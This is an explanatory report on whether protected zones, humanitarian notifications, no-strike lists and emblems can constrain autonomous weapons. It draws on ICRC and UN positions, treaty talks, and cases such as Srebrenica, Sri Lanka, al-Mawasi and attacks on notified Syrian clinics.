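# Whether Protected Zones, No-Strike Lists and Protective Emblems Can Bind Autonomous Weapons

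## What protective arrangements ask of an autonomous weapon

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, forbids armies to attack civilians, hospitals, aid workers and cultural property such as museums and monuments. Soldiers can obey that rule only if they can tell where those people and places are. Since the first Geneva Convention introduced the red cross in 1864, armies and aid organisations have developed several ways to share this information: zones that both sides leave alone, messages giving the position of a clinic or the route of a convoy, military databases of places not to strike, and signs on roofs and vehicles. These arrangements developed around human attackers, who can read a map, remember a briefing, recognise a flag and ask a superior when something looks wrong. An autonomous weapon, which selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once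 activated, does none of these things unless its makers have built in an equivalent.

### Four ways of making protection known

Four protective arrangements may cover a hospital in a town near a front line. The two armies may agree not to fight within a kilometre of it, which makes that area a protected zone, meaning one to be kept free of attack. One side or the United Nations can also declare such a zone. The aid organisation that runs the hospital may send both armies the hospital's coordinates and, before moving patients, the ambulances' route and departure time. Such a message is a humanitarian notification, and soldiers and aid workers often call the practice deconfliction. An army that receives the coordinates, or finds the hospital through its own intelligence, may add it to its no-strike list, the database of places that its forces may not attack. The staff may also paint a red cross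 on the roof. The cross is a protective emblem, a sign that the law of war protects the person or object bearing it.

Three bodies of treaty law stand behind these arrangements. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect hospitals and medical staff, regulate the red cross and red crescent, and let the parties set up hospital and safety zones. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which extended the Conventions with rules on how armies may fight, provides for undefended towns and demilitarised zones, and invites the parties to notify each other of where their fixed medical units stand. The 1954 Hague Convention, on cultural property, supplies the blue shield for monuments, museums and archives. No treaty requires a no-strike list. The list is an army's own means of carrying out a duty in Additional Protocol I, under which those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target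 is neither civilian nor specially protected. (The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, though many of its rules on attacks bind them as customary law.)

Emblems and lists make protection known but do not create it. Additional Protocol I states that a party must respect an enemy medical unit even if it was never notified of the unit's position, and the Protocol's annex on identification makes the same point about emblems. A hospital that nobody has marked, listed or notified to the enemy therefore keeps its full protection until someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy. Agreed zones are a partial exception, because an agreement can protect streets that the general law would leave open to attack.

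The law treats every object as civilian unless it meets the definition of a military objective, whereas a no-strike list identifies only particular objects as off limits. Human attackers can often recognise a protected object missing from the list by looking at it, but software has more trouble doing so. If the list were a weapon's only safeguard, the weapon would treat every unlisted hospital as unprotected.

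### From activation to strike

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral organisation that initiated the Geneva Conventions, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 position paper. Before a mission, people give the weapon a target profile, a stored description of what it may strike. For a type of military vehicle, the profile might combine its outline, the heat it gives off or its radar echo, and how fast and which way it is moving. A commander chooses an area and a time period and activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure heat, light, movement, sound or radio signals, its software compares the readings with the profile, and a match triggers the strike.

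Because the profile is general, the person who activates the weapon chooses only a kind of target. The ICRC stresses that users likely will not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly where or when. The weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A landmine meets the definition, though its profile may be just a weight on a plate. So do the guns that ships use to shoot down incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which are flying explosives that circle over an area until they detect a target.

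A remotely piloted drone may carry the same camera and warhead as an autonomous weapon, but its pilot picks each target. Autonomy in other functions does not make a weapon autonomous under the ICRC's definition, which excludes a missile that steers itself or locks on to a target a person has already chosen.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares autonomous weapons with software that suggests targets to people. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will strike the civilian unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only if a person acts on it. That person may be a weak safeguard, since people tend to trust automated outputs over their own deliberation, but they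 can still take account of an ambulance notification or a red cross. Blanchard and Bruun add that whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon can depend on its setting. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so independently. A protective arrangement that relies on the operator's judgement could therefore work in manual mode and fail in auto-fire mode.

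### What the record of human-controlled weapons can show

Most of the evidence on how protective arrangements fail comes from weapons that people aimed, partly because of how militaries have used autonomous weapons so far. According to the ICRC, they have typically used them against missiles, radars and warships, in places that civilians have left or that barriers keep them out of, and almost always with an operator who watches and can intervene. A gun defending a ship on the open sea, for example, seldom has a hospital in its field of fire. The ICRC sees these constraints loosening as militaries invest in swarms and in loitering munitions for offensive use against more types of target.

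Errors that occur before launch largely carry over from piloted to autonomous weapons. An aid worker may send the wrong coordinates, a headquarters may never forward them, or the list may be a month out of date, whether a pilot or a program then acts on the information. Much the same is true of faults in equipment that both kinds of weapon use, especially satellite navigation.

No person takes a last look at the target before an autonomous weapon strikes. A pilot with bad coordinates may notice ambulances in the courtyard and break off. Strikes that crews call off probably leave less trace than strikes that kill people, so the record of human-controlled weapons may well understate how often crews spared a protected site after the formal arrangement had failed. But human control also allows deliberate attacks, because a pilot can disregard a correct list out of anger or on orders. Software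 does not override a boundary out of anger, although the people who load the boundary can leave it out. Failure rates for one kind of weapon therefore should not be applied to the other.

Mines are the only autonomous weapon with a long record among civilians, and that record is bad. A mine under a road reacts to an ambulance marked with a red cross as it does to an army lorry of the same weight. States responded by restricting mines rather than trying to make them distinguish between the two. As the ICRC recounts, a 1907 treaty required sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them, and a 1996 protocol required fencing, monitoring and limits on how long landmines stay live. An overwhelming majority of states judged even this insufficient for anti-personnel mines and banned them outright in 1997. The precedent favours limiting where and for how long a weapon operates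 over relying on it to recognise what it meets. How far this applies to modern autonomous weapons is uncertain, because they may have cameras, maps and radio links, which mines lack.

### Three senses of "bind"

To ask whether a protected zone can bind an autonomous weapon is to run together a duty, a mechanism and a promise.

A machine cannot owe duties under the law of war, and the ICRC insists that commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision. With an autonomous weapon, they must make that decision earlier. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins when the weapon is activated, so the commander must judge in advance every strike that could follow, across the whole area and period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. If an ambulance convoy will cross the area at three o'clock, a commander who activates the weapon at noon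 must take the convoy into account at noon. The ICRC also holds that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient on their own, because the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful continues after launch. A no-strike list loaded before activation is one such instruction, so it cannot satisfy that duty alone.

The mechanism is a technical limit in the machine, such as a geofence, a boundary stored in the software that the weapon may not cross or strike inside. Such a limit can work perfectly and still not satisfy the legal duty to take all feasible precautions. The ICRC argues that technical features alone do not meet this duty, and that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a different weapon would let a person intervene before the strike, or give civilians an effective warning, the law may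 require the commander to use it. Technical features do matter when a commander chooses between autonomous weapons. The law may require one that a person can quickly deactivate over one that nobody can recall.

The promise is an assurance to the other side and to the people inside the hospital. Doctors deciding whether to evacuate need reason to believe that the weapons overhead will stay out of the zone. A secret geofence gives them no such reason, however well it works. But armies have strong reasons to keep their weapons' software secret, because an enemy could shelter behind anything it knew a weapon would not strike.

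Any combination of these can exist without the rest. A general may sign an agreement in good faith while commanding drones that cannot store a boundary, so the duty exists without the mechanism. Or an army may program its drones to avoid every hospital on a public map without making an agreement with anyone, which makes the hospitals safer but gives the people in them no reason to think they are.

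### The ICRC's position and the case for existing law

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and its 2025 paper sets out what the treaty should contain. The treaty would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and would limit the duration, area and number of strikes. As far as feasible, a human user would have to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time; a weapon that did not permit this would have to destroy or neutralise itself. Targets would have to be military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, and not civilian objects that temporarily become lawful targets because of how someone uses them.

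The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), addressed in August to the expert group that prepares the UN talks on these weapons, explains the last restriction with the example of a bus. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target when an army uses it to move soldiers, and stops being one when it goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon activated while the bus is carrying soldiers, with that type of bus in its target profile, may strike after the bus has returned to civilian use. The group's draft had dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature and contained no ban on weapons that target people, so the ICRC supplied wording for both. In a joint appeal that same month, the ICRC and UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans on their own, Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

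If states adopted all these limits, protective arrangements would matter less. A hospital is never a military objective by nature, so no lawful target profile could describe one. A strike on a tank parked at its gate could still hit the hospital, and a sensor could still misidentify an ambulance as an armoured carrier, but the rule against operating where civilians are present would prevent most such cases. Without these limits, autonomous weapons will operate closer to protected places, and protection will depend much more on zones, no-strike lists and emblems.

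Several major military powers do not want the new treaty, at least for now. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, at the conference that closed in Geneva on 21 November 2026, Russia argued that existing law already governs the technology and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The talks continue, with no decision on whether their result will be binding. On 24 November, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, raised the matter in a statement to the UN Security Council. The ICRC (2026) used the statement's title to demand that no weapon put hostilities beyond human control.

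The view that existing law suffices is stronger than its critics tend to allow. The rules on attack bind the attacker whatever the technology, so a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a hospital breaks them just as one who sends a bomber does. The ICRC itself accepts that existing law prohibits some autonomous weapons altogether, and that a rigorous legal review of each new weapon should already impose many of the limits it wants. But it argues that states disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules, and that a treaty would settle the disagreement.

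*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the same division over lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). States agree that the law of war applies to these weapons but disagree about how it applies and whether it is enough. Supporters of a treaty argue that the law's core principles date from a time when only humans made the judgements in an attack, and that without common rules each country will follow its own. Earlier work at the institute found that many of the differences are old disputes of interpretation that autonomous weapons only intensify.

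For protective arrangements, the dispute is largely about the word "feasible". Both camps can accept that the ban on attacking hospitals covers autonomous weapons. But the law requires feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible given all the circumstances, including military ones. Existing law does not explicitly settle whether an army must load its current no-strike list into every small drone, or keep a radio link open so that it can add a convoy after launch. An army that finds such measures burdensome can call them infeasible. On this point the supporters of a treaty have the better argument. Still, progress need not wait for a treaty to be drafted, since Persi Paoli and colleagues also report significant interest among states in concrete compliance measures, despite their differences over interpretation.

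### The steps between an agreement and a strike

For the hospital near the front line to be safe from an autonomous weapon because of an arrangement, and not by luck, a series of things has to go right:

1. **Agreeing.** The armies, or one of them, accept that the hospital or the ground around it is off limits, and they mean the same ground.
2. **Notifying.** Someone sends the correct position, or the route and time of the ambulances, to the people who plan attacks.
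3. **Listing.** Those people enter it in the no-strike list, keep the entry up to date and get it to the unit that launches the weapon.
4. **Encoding.** Technicians turn the entry into a limit that the weapon's software can apply, and the weapon can fix its own position well enough to apply it.
5. **Recognising.** Where no stored limit covers the hospital or a moving ambulance, the weapon's sensors pick up the emblem or some other mark.
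6. **Authenticating.** The system can tell a genuine mark from a copy that the enemy has put on an ammunition truck.
7. **Handling doubt.** When the signals conflict or disappear, the weapon holds its fire or refers the matter to a person.
8. **Testing.** The army has checked all this under realistic conditions, and can show the other side enough for it to rely on the result.

Few arrangements involve every step. An emblem can protect an ambulance that nobody has told the attacker about, but only if the weapon recognises the emblem. A weapon can avoid a zone stored as coordinates without recognising anything on the ground, but this protection fails if someone jams the weapon's navigation.

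The more steps a protective arrangement depends on, the more likely it is to fail. As a rough illustration, suppose that an arrangement depended on all eight steps, that each worked 95 percent of the time, and that they failed independently. The arrangement would then work about 66 percent of the time. The 95 percent is invented, and the model is too simple, since a weapon that holds its fire when in doubt can make up for a failure at an earlier step. Overlapping arrangements also help. If an emblem and a listed position each worked two times in three and failed independently, both would fail only one time in nine. But independence is hard to achieve. If clerks copied a zone boundary and a no-strike entry from the same wrong coordinates, the two would fail together every time.

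## Agreeing a protected zone

A weapon can keep out of a zone only after people have decided where the zone is, how long it lasts and what is allowed inside it. The law of war offers four ways to set these terms. In all of them, the side that wants a place protected has to give up using it to fight.

### The legal forms

Hospital and safety zones lie away from the front and shelter the wounded, the sick and the civilians least able to look after themselves, such as small children and old people. According to the ICRC's casebook, a hospital zone must be small, thinly populated relative to its housing, clear of military objectives and large factories, and in a place unlikely to become important to the war. Nobody may defend it by military means, and its roads may not carry troops or military stores, even in transit. Neutralised zones are set up where fighting is going on, and shelter wounded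 fighters as well as civilians who take no part in it. A non-defended locality is a town that the side holding it leaves open for the enemy to occupy. A demilitarised zone is an area into which both sides agree not to extend the fighting.

| Form | Whose consent | What has to leave | Marking and supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and safety zone | One state can set it up; the enemy must recognise it by agreement | Military objectives, troops and military traffic | Red bands or a red cross; inspectors under the treaty's model agreement |
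| Neutralised zone | Both sides, in writing | Anyone fighting or doing military work | As the agreement provides |
| Non-defended locality | The side holding the town can declare it alone, if it meets the conditions | Fighters, mobile weapons and military equipment | Signs agreed with the enemy, who may occupy the town |
| Demilitarised zone | Both sides, orally or in writing | Fighters, mobile weapons and military equipment | Agreed signs; supervision if the parties want it |

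Oblique red bands on a white background mark the buildings and outer edges of a hospital and safety zone. A zone for the wounded and sick alone carries the red cross or red crescent instead. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Protected areas and zones*, using the bands to deceive an enemy is a war crime. The treaties provide for these zones in wars between states, but the parties to a civil war can adopt them by special agreement, as the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* explains.

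For an autonomous weapon, the third column of the table matters most. If a zone contains no fighters or weapons, an army loses little by programming its weapons never to strike there. But if the enemy keeps a mortar in the zone, the army will want an exception for the mortar, and a person or a machine then has to decide when the exception applies.

### Zones that both sides accepted

The zones with the best record have been small. In Jerusalem in 1948, the ICRC ran neutralised zones around a few large buildings while Jewish and Arab forces fought for the city. Chatham House, the London research institute, lists later ones in Nicosia (1974), Saigon (1975) and the Croatian town of Osijek (1991). These zones were in areas of active combat and sheltered relatively few people, usually the wounded and sick. The encyclopedia entry *Safe Zones* reports that during the siege of Dubrovnik, which began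 in 1991, the parties set up two neutral zones with the ICRC's help.

During the Falklands war of 1982, Britain and Argentina agreed on a neutral circle of sea, the "Red Cross Box", where hospital ships from both sides could operate in safety. Chatham House says it was about 20 nautical miles across and held four British and three Argentine ships. Of all the historical zones, this would be the easiest to program into an autonomous weapon, because a centre point and a radius describe it completely. Nobody lived there, and neither side had reason to want that piece of sea.

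No outside force was there to punish violations of these zones. ICRC delegates could watch, carry messages and protest, but the parties had to restrain their own troops, and that was not always enough. *Safe Zones* describes the zones of the 1970s in Bangladesh, Cyprus and Vietnam as successful "to some degree", while one in Phnom Penh quickly collapsed. The successes are weaker evidence for zones than they seem, since armies agree most readily to spare places they had little wish to attack. Still, a zone can reduce the danger to a hospital in a besieged city from stray shells and from gunners who do not know it is there, even when neither command wants to hit it.

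### Srebrenica

The attacking side never genuinely accepted the protected zone around Srebrenica, in eastern Bosnia. By the spring of 1993, Bosnian Serb forces had confined 50,000 to 60,000 people, most of them Muslims, to about 150 square kilometres of mountains around the town. On 16 April the UN Security Council demanded, in resolution 819, that everyone treat "Srebrenica and its surroundings" as a safe area. According to the UN's 1999 report on the town's fall, the Council drew no boundary, placed no specific restrictions on the Bosnian government's army and gave the peacekeepers neither the resources nor the mandate to enforce its demands.

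The peacekeepers sought consent instead. On 18 April they got the two opposing commanders to sign a demilitarisation agreement, but it also failed to define the area. The Bosnian government's commander took it to mean the town alone, and the Serbs disagreed. A Council mission that visited a week later gave the size of the safe area as 4.5 by 0.5 kilometres, less than a sixtieth of the enclave. A second agreement, on 8 May, covered the entire enclave and named it a demilitarised zone under Additional Protocol I. Crimes of War faults the UN for never defining the limits of its safe areas in Bosnia. That criticism is fair of the Council's resolutions, but the UN report counts Srebrenica and neighbouring Zepa as delineated, and both still fell.

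Neither side did what it had promised. The government's commander later said he had ordered his men not to hand over any working weapons. They gave up about 300 weapons, many of them broken, and moved others out of town. The peacekeepers, who had been told not to be too zealous, announced that the demilitarisation had succeeded. The Serbs were supposed to pull back their heavy weapons once the defenders had disarmed, but they never did.

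Meanwhile the Council extended the scheme to five more towns, and in June it authorised the peacekeepers to "deter attacks", deliberately avoiding the words "protect" and "defend". Their commander estimated that he would need about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks through strength. The Council approved 7,600 and relied on the threat of air strikes. In July 1995, some 2,000 Serb soldiers with armour and artillery advanced on Srebrenica, which had 150 lightly armed Dutch combat troops. The Dutch fired warning shots but never shot directly at the attackers. After taking the town, the Serbs murdered its men and boys. Global Issues' *UN establishes International Day of reflection for Srebrenica genocide* (2024) gives the UN's figure of at least 8,372 dead.

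The Serbs cited raids by the armed men inside as a reason for their attack. The UN investigators found no credible evidence that the raids had provoked it. In the largest raid, two weeks before the town fell, the raiders killed up to four Serbs and took about 100 sheep. The raids still breached the zone's terms, and they gave the attacker a pretext that outsiders too readily believed.

The UN report concluded that a zone must either be agreed by the parties and free of troops, or be defended by a credible military force, but Srebrenica met neither condition.

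### Sri Lanka and al-Mawasi

In Sri Lanka and Gaza, the attacking side drew the zone itself. In January 2009, as the Sri Lankan army closed in on the Tamil Tigers, a separatist force, the government declared a no-fire zone in the north-east and encouraged civilians to gather there. It declared two more as the front moved, each smaller than the last. The Tigers had not agreed to the zones. They kept fighters and guns among the civilians and shot people who tried to leave. In 2011, a panel of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General found credible allegations that the army had shelled all three zones on a large scale, even after the government had indicated it would stop using heavy weapons. The government denied targeting civilians. Nobody there could enforce the zones against either side.

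Al-Mawasi is a narrow strip of coast in southern Gaza. Israel began directing civilians there in October 2023 and later enlarged and redrew the area. Hamas had not consented to it, and in November 2023 the heads of the main UN aid agencies said they would take no part in a safe zone set up without the agreement of all the parties. Israel decided what the designation meant. It told civilians the area was safer but kept the option of attacking it, and it continued to strike there, saying that Hamas fighters were hiding in the area. In July 2024 Israeli aircraft attacked Mohammed Deif, the head of Hamas's armed wing, in al-Mawasi, and Gaza's health ministry counted at least 90 dead.

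### Which failures a machine limit could have prevented

If all the Serb artillery around Srebrenica had carried a geofence covering the enclave, the Serb command would have removed it before the offensive. The UN report states plainly that the purpose of the attack was to kill or expel the inhabitants, so there was no error for software to prevent. A geofence on the guns also would not have stopped the executions, which men carried out with rifles.

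Encoding the zone in software would have exposed the dispute over its boundary sooner, because software needs coordinates and the phrase "Srebrenica and its surroundings" gives none. But unless both sides had to load the same file, one could have loaded a zone of two square kilometres and the other a zone of 150, and both could have reported full compliance.

In Sri Lanka, if the government had truly ordered its gunners to stop, a limit built into the guns would have enforced the order on batteries that were ignoring it. But nobody would have installed the limit if the promise was meant only for foreign audiences. Shelling on the scale the panel described, across three zones and several months, is hard to blame on a few disobedient batteries. At al-Mawasi, a stored boundary might have prevented a mistaken strike, but senior commanders approved the attack on Deif and would have overridden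 it. The repeated redrawing of the zone would also have caused trouble, since a weapon with last month's map would treat newly added streets as unprotected.

Machine limits would have done the most good in the zones that both sides accepted. A commander who has agreed to spare a hospital wants every weapon under his command to spare it, but an autonomous weapon without such a limit may hit it without anyone having decided to. The limits make protection reliable only when an army is already willing to spare the zone. They still matter, because as armies hand more strikes to software, errors may cause a larger share of the harm.

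Even a zone that all sides respect can endanger the people outside it. When diplomats debated safe areas for Bosnia in 1992, critics warned that naming some places safe would imply that the rest were not, and would invite attacks on them. An army could make the same mistake in software by blocking strikes inside the zone and treating everything outside it as clear of civilians, when many people will always be unable or unwilling to move. The zone should therefore add restrictions inside its boundary without relaxing the checks a weapon applies elsewhere.

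### Closing areas to autonomous weapons

Some proposals would ban a type of weapon from an area without restricting other fighting there. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested that states declare certain areas off-limits to autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. Their main concern was accidental war, so they had in mind demilitarised zones, disputed waters and the airspace above them. They also named areas near civilian objects, such as the flight paths of airliners.

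They acknowledged that the areas where an accident is most likely to start a war are the ones whose ownership states dispute, and that a government may fear weakening its claim by keeping its machines out. They therefore expected such agreements to work best where the parties already accept that an area is in dispute and have procedures for keeping their forces apart. An established ceasefire line fits that description better than a town under assault.

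Horowitz and Scharre draw a further warning from the First World War. The rules for stopping merchant ships required submarines to surface, where they were easy to sink. Submarines were too useful to give up, and the rules collapsed. An agreement to keep autonomous weapons out of an area will come under the same strain if jamming cuts the link between pilots and their drones, because a side that keeps to it will then have no drones there.

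An area rule is easier to check than most limits on software, because the other side can see whether a drone has entered the area but cannot read its code. The other side usually cannot see whether the drone has a pilot, so a rule against all armed drones would be easier to police than one against autonomous drones. CNAS (2024) has since raised the broader option, asking whether states should curtail uncrewed systems in specific areas, or only certain categories such as armed ones.

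Sarajevo is a partial precedent. Being able to see violations there helped only once someone was prepared to act on them. The UN and NATO required the Bosnian Serbs to keep heavy weapons out of a 20-kilometre zone around the city. The rule was simple and heavy guns are easy to see, but the Serbs agreed to the withdrawal that ended the siege only after NATO had bombed them for two weeks in 1995.

The UN now wants to go much further than closing selected areas. On 22 September 2026, its humanitarian office, OCHA, issued an appeal to global leaders titled "Take fighting and armed drones out of populated areas" (listed by UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre). Drones caused more than 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan's war in the first four months of 2026, killing at least 880 people, according to UN News' *Armed drones leading cause of civilian death in Sudan war* (2026). The Global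 Protection Cluster's *Civilian Protection in 2026* (2026) records 1,143 drone attacks in Gaza between November 2024 and October 2025, which killed 2,079 Palestinians, including 347 children. The Secretary-General's report on civilians in war (United Nations, 2026) calls the growing use of drones to deliver explosives in urban areas a worrying trend.

None of these figures separates autonomous drones from piloted ones, so they support restricting all armed drones better than restricting only autonomous ones. An army could keep its drones out of populated areas without its enemy's agreement, and most protected zones have failed for lack of that agreement. But it would have to define "populated". A fixed map of towns would miss a new camp of 20,000 displaced people, and an army fighting street by street has the strongest motive to decide that a district's residents have left.

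### A zone agreement as data

To see what a machine could take from an agreement, consider an invented one for the hospital near the front line:

1. The zone is the ground within 1,000 metres of the hospital's main door.
2. The agreement runs from 06:00 on 1 March to 06:00 on 31 March.
3. Neither party will attack the zone, station forces in it or move troops or weapons through it.
4. Patients, medical staff and relief supplies may enter and leave at any time.
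5. The agreement ends early if a party commits a serious breach and does not correct it within 24 hours of a warning from the supervisor.

| Clause | What the weapon can store | What it cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundary | Coordinates of the door; radius of 1,000 metres | Whether the parties meant to close the air above the ground too |
| 2. Dates | Start and end, in one agreed time standard | What protection remains after the end |
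| 3. Prohibited activity | No strikes inside the boundary | Whether soldiers on a lorry are going to the front or to the operating theatre |
| 4. Permitted activity | Nothing extra inside the zone, since all strikes there are blocked | Whether a lorry approaching from outside carries relief supplies |
| 5. End conditions | A status, "in force" or "ended", that only named people can change | Whether a breach is serious, and whether anyone has corrected it |

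The phrase "attack the zone" is ambiguous because it could refer to where the target is or where the harm falls. A weapon could strike a vehicle 1,010 metres from the door, just outside a 1,000-metre boundary, and throw fragments 50 metres, reaching 40 metres inside the zone. If the parties care about where the harm falls, they should add a margin at least as wide as the weapon's effects. A 50-metre margin enlarges the protected area by about a tenth, and the margin would need to be wider to allow for error in the weapon's estimate of its own position.

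If a program deletes the zone when the agreement ends at 06:00 on 31 March, it will treat the hospital like any other building from then on, even though only the extra protection of the surrounding streets has lapsed. The army therefore needs an entry for the zone that expires with the agreement and a separate entry for the hospital that remains in force afterwards.

Under clause 3, the attacker must not strike, and whoever holds the hospital must keep troops out. The weapon can comply with the attacker's duty without checking whether the holder is meeting the other one. Engineers may want to link the two, so that the weapon holds its fire unless its camera detects a tank inside the line. That would in effect leave the weapon's software to determine under clause 5 that the breach was serious, and the strike would go ahead without the warning and the 24 hours.

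If there is a tank in the zone, it is safer for the autonomous weapon to keep treating the zone as protected until a person changes the zone's status. The drawback is that a side that cheats can shelter its tank for at least a day. The parties could shorten the deadline, or let a commander order a strike with a piloted weapon if the tank opens fire. They should settle this before signing, because the defenders of Srebrenica kept weapons inside their zone and the Serbs exaggerated what the defenders did with them.

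## Notifying the parties of sites and movements

A protected zone needs an agreement, or at least a declaration, but an aid organisation can send a humanitarian notification to any army willing to read it. *Reviewing Guidance and Perspectives on Humanitarian Notification Systems for Deconfliction* (Bebbington, Fang-Horvath et al., 2022) reports that the UN and the United States have run at least 13 such notification systems in 11 crises since 2011. The paper separates notification from deconfliction. Aid organisations control only the notification, and armies deconflict by taking the notified sites and movements into account when they plan attacks.

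The study's interviewees disagreed even about what the systems were for. Some described them as a channel for information, others as a form of physical protection. Few soldiers took part, so the study is a better guide to how aid organisations see the systems than to how armies use them. It also leaves out the ICRC and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which prefer to make their own arrangements with each party.

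### From the aid organisation to the army

The fullest account of how a notification travels comes from Syria, where a UN Board of Inquiry examined the system after attacks on places that it listed. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, set the system up in 2014, and aid organisations could choose whether to join. Hamza, in *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, reproduces much of the Board's published summary, which describes seven steps in use since September 2019:

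1. The aid organisation fills in a standard form and emails it to a central address.
2. OCHA plots the coordinates on a map and sends the map back.
3. The organisation confirms that the map shows the right place.
4. OCHA gives the notification a reference number.
5. OCHA sends it to the international coalition, Turkey and Russia, and to the American and Russian chairs of a diplomatic group on Syria. The organisation can ask OCHA to leave some of them out.
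6. OCHA asks the recipients to acknowledge the notification.
7. The recipients acknowledge it.

The map check was introduced only after the attacks that the Board examined. At the time, OCHA forwarded coordinates exactly as it received them, and organisations had no standard way of establishing them. An error of one in the second decimal place of a latitude moves a clinic by about 1.1 kilometres, enough to put it outside a zone with a radius of 1,000 metres. Staff who know the town will probably notice the error on a map, but they could easily miss it in a column of figures.

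An acknowledgement proves only that the message arrived. The army may still doubt that the building is a clinic, and the location may never get from the officer who answers OCHA's emails to the no-strike list, let alone to a weapon. The Board found that OCHA had not consistently required even acknowledgements, or asked the parties to accept that the sites were humanitarian. A reply would be more useful if it included whether the army had entered or rejected the notification, the reason for any rejection, and which commands had received it.

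None of the seven steps covers changes. A clinic that moves has to add its new address and withdraw the old one. If only the withdrawal gets through, the army has no record of the clinic. If only the addition gets through, the army keeps avoiding an empty building, and if enemy forces move in, the army has a reason to distrust the rest of the list. The reference number at least lets a sender link a correction to the original entry.

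OCHA presented the system as a way to help the parties meet duties they already had, since a notification, like an emblem, does not create protection. But in its guidance OCHA described the system as designed to identify and protect aid workers and their sites, though it also warned against using it as a "protection tool". Some aid organisations came to see the system as a substitute for the law. The Board suggested renaming it the "Humanitarian Notification Mechanism", which describes what the aid side does without implying that the military side has agreed to anything.

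### Fixed sites and moving convoys

The coordinates of a building can stay correct for years, while a convoy's position goes out of date within minutes. In March 2018, OCHA sent Russia the coordinates of a health centre in Kafr Nabutha, Hama province, and they were still accurate when the centre came under attack 14 months later.

Suppose a convoy is due to leave its depot at 10:00 and drive 60 kilometres at 40 kilometres an hour, arriving at 11:30, but leaves 30 minutes late. When it sets off at 10:30, it is already 20 kilometres behind the position given by the notified timetable (40 × 0.5), and it stays that far behind for the next hour. At 11:30, when the timetable shows it as arrived, it still has 20 kilometres to drive.

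A weapon that avoided only the notified position would protect an empty stretch of road for most of the journey. After 11:30 it would treat the whole road as clear of the convoy. No pilot would be there to guess that a line of white trucks was running late, so the weapon would have to recognise the convoy itself or receive a correction.

Corrections take time too. If a message takes 15 minutes to pass from the driver through the aid organisation, the relay and the headquarters to the weapon, the convoy will be 10 kilometres beyond its reported position when the message arrives. A weapon with no radio link after launch cannot receive the correction.

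The army could instead protect the whole road until the convoy has arrived. A strip 500 metres wide on each side of a 60-kilometre road covers about 60 square kilometres. An army might agree not to attack in that area for two hours for one convoy, but probably not for dozens of convoys a day. Protection should end when the convoy reports its arrival, not when the timetable runs out. A lost arrival message would then keep the road protected for longer than necessary, which would restrict the army but not endanger the convoy.

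Notifying the parties of movements is worth the effort because much of the violence happens on the road. Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Report* (2026) records that 27 percent of violent incidents against aid workers in 2025 occurred on the road, compared with 20 percent at offices, compounds and project sites. These incidents include kidnappings and shootings, which notifying an air force would not prevent.

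### Listed hospitals in Syria

In April 2020 the UN published the Board's findings on six attacks in north-west Syria. Four had hit medical or child-protection centres whose locations OCHA had sent to Russia, the Syrian government's main military ally.

| Place and date (2019) | Who had received the location | Who the Board thought responsible |
|---|---|---|
| School, Madiq Castle, 28 April | Not on the list | Syrian government or its allies: "highly probable" |
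| Health centre, Rakaya, 3 May | Russia | Syrian government: "highly probable" |
| Health centre, Kafr Nabutha, 7 May | Russia | Syrian government and its allies: "plausible" |
| Nayrab refugee camp, 14 May | The coalition and Turkey | Armed opposition groups or the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham: "probable" |
| Surgical hospital, Kafr Nobol, 4 July | Russia | Syrian government or its allies: "highly probable" |
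| Child-protection centre, Ariha, 28 July | Russia | Syrian government or its allies: "highly probable" |

The entries for the school and the surgical hospital draw on BBC's *Syria War* (2020) and The Moscow Times' *UN Refrains From Directly Blaming Russia for Syria Hospital Attacks* (2020).

The Board found that the coordinates for Rakaya, Kafr Nabutha and Ariha were accurate, so wrong coordinates do not explain the attacks there. But OCHA never sent locations directly to the Syrian government. It expected Russia to pass them on, and the Board could not establish whether Russia did. If Russia did, the Syrian air force bombed places it knew were clinics. Otherwise, the most likely attacker was never notified. The Nayrab notification did not reach the likely attackers, because OCHA sent nothing to opposition groups.

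At Rakaya, a bomb fell about 100 metres from the health centre on 1 May, and two days later an explosion 15 metres away put the centre out of service. At Ariha, a strike hit 50 metres from the child-protection centre, and the next day another hit two or three metres from it. Someone may have been correcting their aim, although repeated bombing of a small town could produce the same pattern. The Syrian government had told the UN that terrorists had taken over every health facility in Idlib province. The Board received no evidence that this was true of Rakaya, and found that the centre was still providing health care.

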